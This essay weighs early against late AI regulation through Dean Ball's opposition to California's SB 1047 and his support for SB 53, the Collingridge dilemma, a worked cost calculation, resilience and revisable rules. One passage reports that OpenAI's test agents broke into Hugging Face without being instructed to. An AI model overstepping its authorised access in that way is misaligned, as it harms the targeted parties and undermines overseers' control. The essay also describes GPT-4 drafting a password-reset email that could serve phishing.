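In his February 2024 newsletter essay *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball attacked SB 1047, the Californian bill on advanced AI, partly because it required developers to rule out dangerous abilities in a model before they trained it. He wrote that developers can predict a model's rough test scores but not every ability it will have. A supporter of the bill could use the same fact to argue that developers should have safeguards ready before they find out what a model can do.

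People who agree that AI's effects are unpredictable can still disagree about whether to regulate early or late, because the choice depends more on which mistake would be harder to undo. Ball worries about being stuck with a bad rule, while people who want early rules worry that nobody will be able to control a harmful technology.

### Ball's case for regulating late

"Regulation invites path dependency," Ball told 80,000 Hours, meaning that an early choice can make later alternatives difficult or impossible. His example was open models, which anyone can download and modify. He thought it would be a very big problem for everyone else if one AI company were worth $50 trillion, and that wide access to powerful models might prevent such a concentration of power. An early law that made open models impractical could therefore make that concentration more likely. But he also said open models might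 turn out to be a terrible idea, and he could not tell whether AI companies would come to resemble public utilities or Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly.

Ball also did not want a law to assume how engineers would solve a particular technical problem. The models of September 2025 could not learn new skills on the job as a person does. Engineers might fix this by giving a model an enormous working memory, which Ball thought would change little about how to regulate it. Or they might let the model update its own parameters as it works, and it could then keep changing after its safety tests.

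Ball also expects AI to change government itself, so he sees little point in extending old agencies' powers to cover AI. He fears that interest groups would take over any new regulator. Once AI threatens the jobs of teachers, actors or therapists, he expects them to press the regulator for protection, even if it was created to prevent pandemics. He pointed to Illinois and Nevada, which have passed laws against chatbots providing mental health services, and called this "just ugly interest group politics", though legislators could also have been worried about patients.

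Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats. The danger that quantum computers pose to encryption is his clearest case, because cryptographers knew both the problem and the remedy. He puts biological and computer security in the same group, although they are less well defined, and supports work such as watching for new outbreaks and using AI to defend computers. He also accepts measures that would be useful however the technology develops. In practice, he wants the size of each step to match how well people understand the problem.

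### Why Ball opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53

The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and others that performed about as well. Before training one, a developer would have to declare, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous abilities, such as helping someone do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not declare this could still train the model if it met extra conditions, such as being able to shut the model down completely. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would write standards and charge developers fees.

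Ball argued that no developer could honestly make the declaration. He had GPT-4 write a plausible email asking a wastewater plant's staff to reset their passwords. A hacker could turn the email into an attack by adding a malicious link, but whether the attack worked would depend largely on the plant's security, which the model's developer does not control. Ball compared the requirement to asking Apple to guarantee that nobody would do serious harm with a MacBook it had not yet built. He also wrote that anyone who signed a declaration that turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony. That seems to overstate the risk, since perjury normally requires knowing that the statement is false.

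California's legislators softened the bill in August 2024, but Ball still opposed it. In *SB 1047 is Amended* he complained that a state board would do much of what the Frontier Model Division would have done, and would face the same political pressure. The bill also relied on safety standards that did not yet exist, and he thought its liability rules would make it very hard to release the most advanced models openly, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. He conceded that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with foreseeable harms. But he did not think they were that dangerous yet, and wrote that "public policy should react to known facts". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

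A year later Ball supported SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 1047 would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms their models caused, whereas SB 53 focuses on transparency. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A committee analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

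Ball told 80,000 Hours that the evidence had changed. About a month after the SB 1047 amendments, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. After trying it, Ball thought superhuman ability in mathematics, and perhaps coding, was close. But SB 53 also left out most of what he had disliked in SB 1047, though it kept the computing threshold. He had already told a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea, and Mowshowitz had argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was the main thing the earlier bill added to existing law. If Mowshowitz was right, Ball accepted much of what SB 1047 would have achieved, without the parts that would do the most damage if mistaken.

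His demand for known facts has held up less well. In an April 2024 email, published by Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he described models that break the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Just over two years later, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A legislature that waited for such an event would have lost two years of preparation. But nobody has shown that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Ball was also right when he said in September 2025 that there had been no catastrophe the bill would have avoided, though a year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

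### Collingridge's dilemma

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, replied that a government that waits to see a problem clearly may act too late, because rules and the means to enforce them take time to set up. He added that AI will keep changing, so there will be no perfect moment to act. Legislators could pass something early and improve it each year, as a software company does with a product. But he admitted that governments are bad at this and often pass a law and then move on.

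The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Tarring the roads dealt with the dust, but by the time smog and congestion became obvious, millions of people depended on their cars.

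Ball applies the same reasoning to rules. Early on, legislators don't know which rule they need. Later, the rule is hard to change because companies, lawyers and officials have organised their work around it, and some of them profit from it. Laws and technologies can both become entrenched, so the dilemma alone does not favour acting early or late.

Governments do sometimes regain control of an old technology, but it can take most of a century. Leaded petrol went on sale to American drivers in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

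Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is as useful for choosing a law as for choosing a technology.

### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the cost of correcting a mistake. Suppose a government is considering a rule that nobody could repeal. If the rule turns out to be needed, it gains 10 units of public benefit, and if not, it loses 10. With even odds:

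acting now = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

If the government waits until the truth is known, it can adopt the rule only if it is needed. But if it is, some harm, *d*, will happen in the meantime:

waiting = ½ × (10 − *d*)

Waiting is better as long as *d* is below 10. Now suppose the government could repeal a mistaken rule, so that the mistake cost only 2:

acting now = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4

Acting now is then better once *d* is above 2. The only change is in how hard the rule is to undo, while knowledge about AI stays the same.

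When the odds are not even, acting now is better if:

chance the rule is needed × harm done while waiting > chance it is not needed × cost of a mistaken rule

The table shows how large the harm from waiting must be before acting now is better.

| Chance the rule is needed | Mistaken rule costs 10 | Mistaken rule costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 90 | more than 18 |
| 50% | more than 10 | more than 2 |
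| 90% | more than 1.1 | more than 0.2 |

Two people could therefore agree about how likely AI is to be dangerous and still disagree about policy, because one expects a bad law to last and the other expects serious harm while lawmakers wait. This also suggests why someone could sensibly oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53. SB 53's duty to publish safety plans would waste some staff time if it proved pointless, but if SB 1047's liability rules had driven developers away from open models for ten years, repealing the rules might not have brought them back.

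Wiblin's missed deadline makes waiting look worse. Suppose there is only an even chance that the government can still impose the rule once it knows the truth. Waiting is then worth half of (5 − *d*). Even if the delay does no harm, that is only 2.5, less than the 4 from a repealable rule. Waiting beats the permanent rule only if *d* is below 5.

The example also assumes that the truth emerges by itself. Researchers still disagree about social media, and a government that waited for them to agree might wait a very long time. Some rules would shorten the wait by making companies disclose what happens when people use their products, but the calculation leaves out this benefit.

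Nobody knows the right numbers to put in the formula, either. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some restrictions on AI would reduce the danger or increase it. These are good reasons not to set policy by the formula, though the formula can still help people find out what they disagree about.

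Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, thinks at least some of the numbers can be estimated. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of losing a particular building without knowing the odds that someone will bomb it. Insurers might similarly estimate the cost of a week without card payments. That would give legislators a rough value for *d* in that case, though insurers cannot price effects that nobody has thought of.

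For irreversible harm such as human extinction, *d* would be so large that waiting would be the worse choice at almost any odds. The argument would then be about whether the rule would prevent the harm.

### Resilience

A government can also prepare for harm without knowing what will cause it, by building resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* uses Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens's definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and must become central. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to look for ways to improve resilience.

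Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many measures they think would help however AI develops. They want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, hire more technical experts and fund research on risks. They also favour early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Ball could support many of these measures because they do not commit a country to one view of AI's future.

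But they also want several regulators instead of one, and they want powerful models, including open ones, to be widely available. They think restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, where one theft or one bad decision could affect everyone. They acknowledge that wide access might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. People who fear such an AI often want only a few developers, so that governments can watch them closely. Uncertainty about AI's future does not settle this dispute, because each side's precaution increases the danger that the other side fears.

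Resilience works best against sudden disruptions that call for much the same response whatever their cause. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can survive a cyberattack, a faulty update or the bankruptcy of its AI supplier. Such a fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, for example if a water company automates its pumps and the engineers who could run them by hand retire. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

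Spare capacity costs money, though, and a firm that pays for it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Backups can also fail together if they all run on the same AI model. And fallbacks do little about gradual change. Paper records would not help a graduate whom no firm hires, or stop people from losing influence over companies and governments.

### Watching for effects nobody predicted

People have to notice a harm before they can correct it. In May 2026, researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They gave society's resilience its own heading because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also called for more work on measuring AI's downstream effects, work they thought was badly neglected in current research. These effects are hard to measure because they are spread across many people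 and institutions.

Monitoring might reveal some problems early. In one study they cited, Dai and colleagues analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. But the researchers already knew which subject had turned out to matter. Someone watching the forum at the time would have seen discussion of many subjects increase and would have had to guess which ones were signs of trouble.

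The Singapore participants also suggested testing some AI products the way doctors test drugs, starting with small, controlled trials and gradually adding more people. This would help establish what causes changes as well as detect them. If an AI company released a new feature in some randomly chosen regions a few months before others, researchers could compare the regions, as economists did with colleges that got Facebook at different times. They would probably detect a strong effect on users' sleep or schoolwork, but they would miss effects that appear only once nearly everyone has the feature, such as employers no longer trusting written applications.

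Public records of AI incidents have gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. They also say that remarkably little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. SB 53 should add some evidence, but amendments narrowed what developers must disclose, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm, so companies need not report certain near misses. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, although they must give state officials confidential summaries. The Hugging Face break-in showed that outsiders have a stake in those assessments.

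Monitoring also depends on choosing the right measure, as the French figures on hiring and redundancies showed. A study of only AI users would miss people who never use AI but lose work to those who do.

### Rules that officials can revise

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems into fixed categories of risk. He imagines a law that classes AI used in hiring as high-risk and requires audits for bias. In this scenario, companies avoid the audits by splitting a hiring system into parts, such as a program that filters applications, another that recommends candidates, and a person who usually follows the recommendation. Each part falls below the legal threshold, but together they discriminate as much as before. Small firms that can't afford to rearrange their systems leave the market. Paz offers no data, so the scenario shows how such a law could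 fail but not how often one would.

He wants legislators to treat rules as provisional and to include, from the start, procedures for revising or withdrawing them. He also wants regulators to look at results across the whole system. In his example, they would check who actually gets hired, which could expose the discrimination that the separate audits missed. He writes that early rules can push a system onto a path that is hard to correct with later rules, which is close to Ball's main objection.

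The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law of this type, is less rigid than the criticism suggests. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Those categories were out of date within two years, because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024. The Act also allows the Commission to add new uses to the high-risk list without new legislation.

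*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that safety needs continual adjustment and that no single test can guarantee it, because AI systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. In one hypothetical example, an AI system helps a drug company study a harmless interaction between proteins. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No regulator could have classified the work correctly in advance. A revisable rule would let officials restrict such work once they knew about the pathogen, but they could not recall results that the company had already published.

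Großmann also thinks that living with AI may change what people value. If people gradually accept machines making decisions they once wanted to make themselves, a regulator that surveys public satisfaction every few years may find no problem. A permanent record of what people said they wanted before the technology arrived would reveal the change, but it could not show whether their earlier or later view was better.

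Ball proposes a flexible form of oversight in which several private organisations would supervise AI companies, and the government would license these supervisors and occasionally audit them. He told 80,000 Hours he was about 65 to 70 per cent happy with the proposal. One of the supervisors' tools would come from American bank supervision, where an official can issue a "matter requiring attention" to warn a bank that something it is doing, though legal, could get out of hand. The official checks again some months later. Such a warning could catch a problem that no rule covers. But American bank supervision is secret by design, and if AI supervisors worked the same way, outsiders could not tell whether they were supervising well. Competing supervisors might also attract clients by being lenient, as critics accused credit-rating agencies of doing before the financial crisis of 2008.

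Temporary rules may be harder to end than the repeal cost of 2 in the worked example implies. In 2002 the United States Congress set up a terrorism insurance programme that was due to end after three years, but by the end of 2019 it had renewed the programme four times. The renewals may only mean that the programme was useful, but the insurers and property owners who rely on it also have a strong reason to ask for each one.

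An expiry date at least makes legislators vote again, but a rule people still need might lapse. A regulator with the power to rewrite its own rules could correct them much faster, and Paz wants regulators to have that power. Ball thinks it would increase the danger of capture, because an agency that can change its rules in a few months is worth more to a teachers' union or an AI company than one that has to ask the legislature first.
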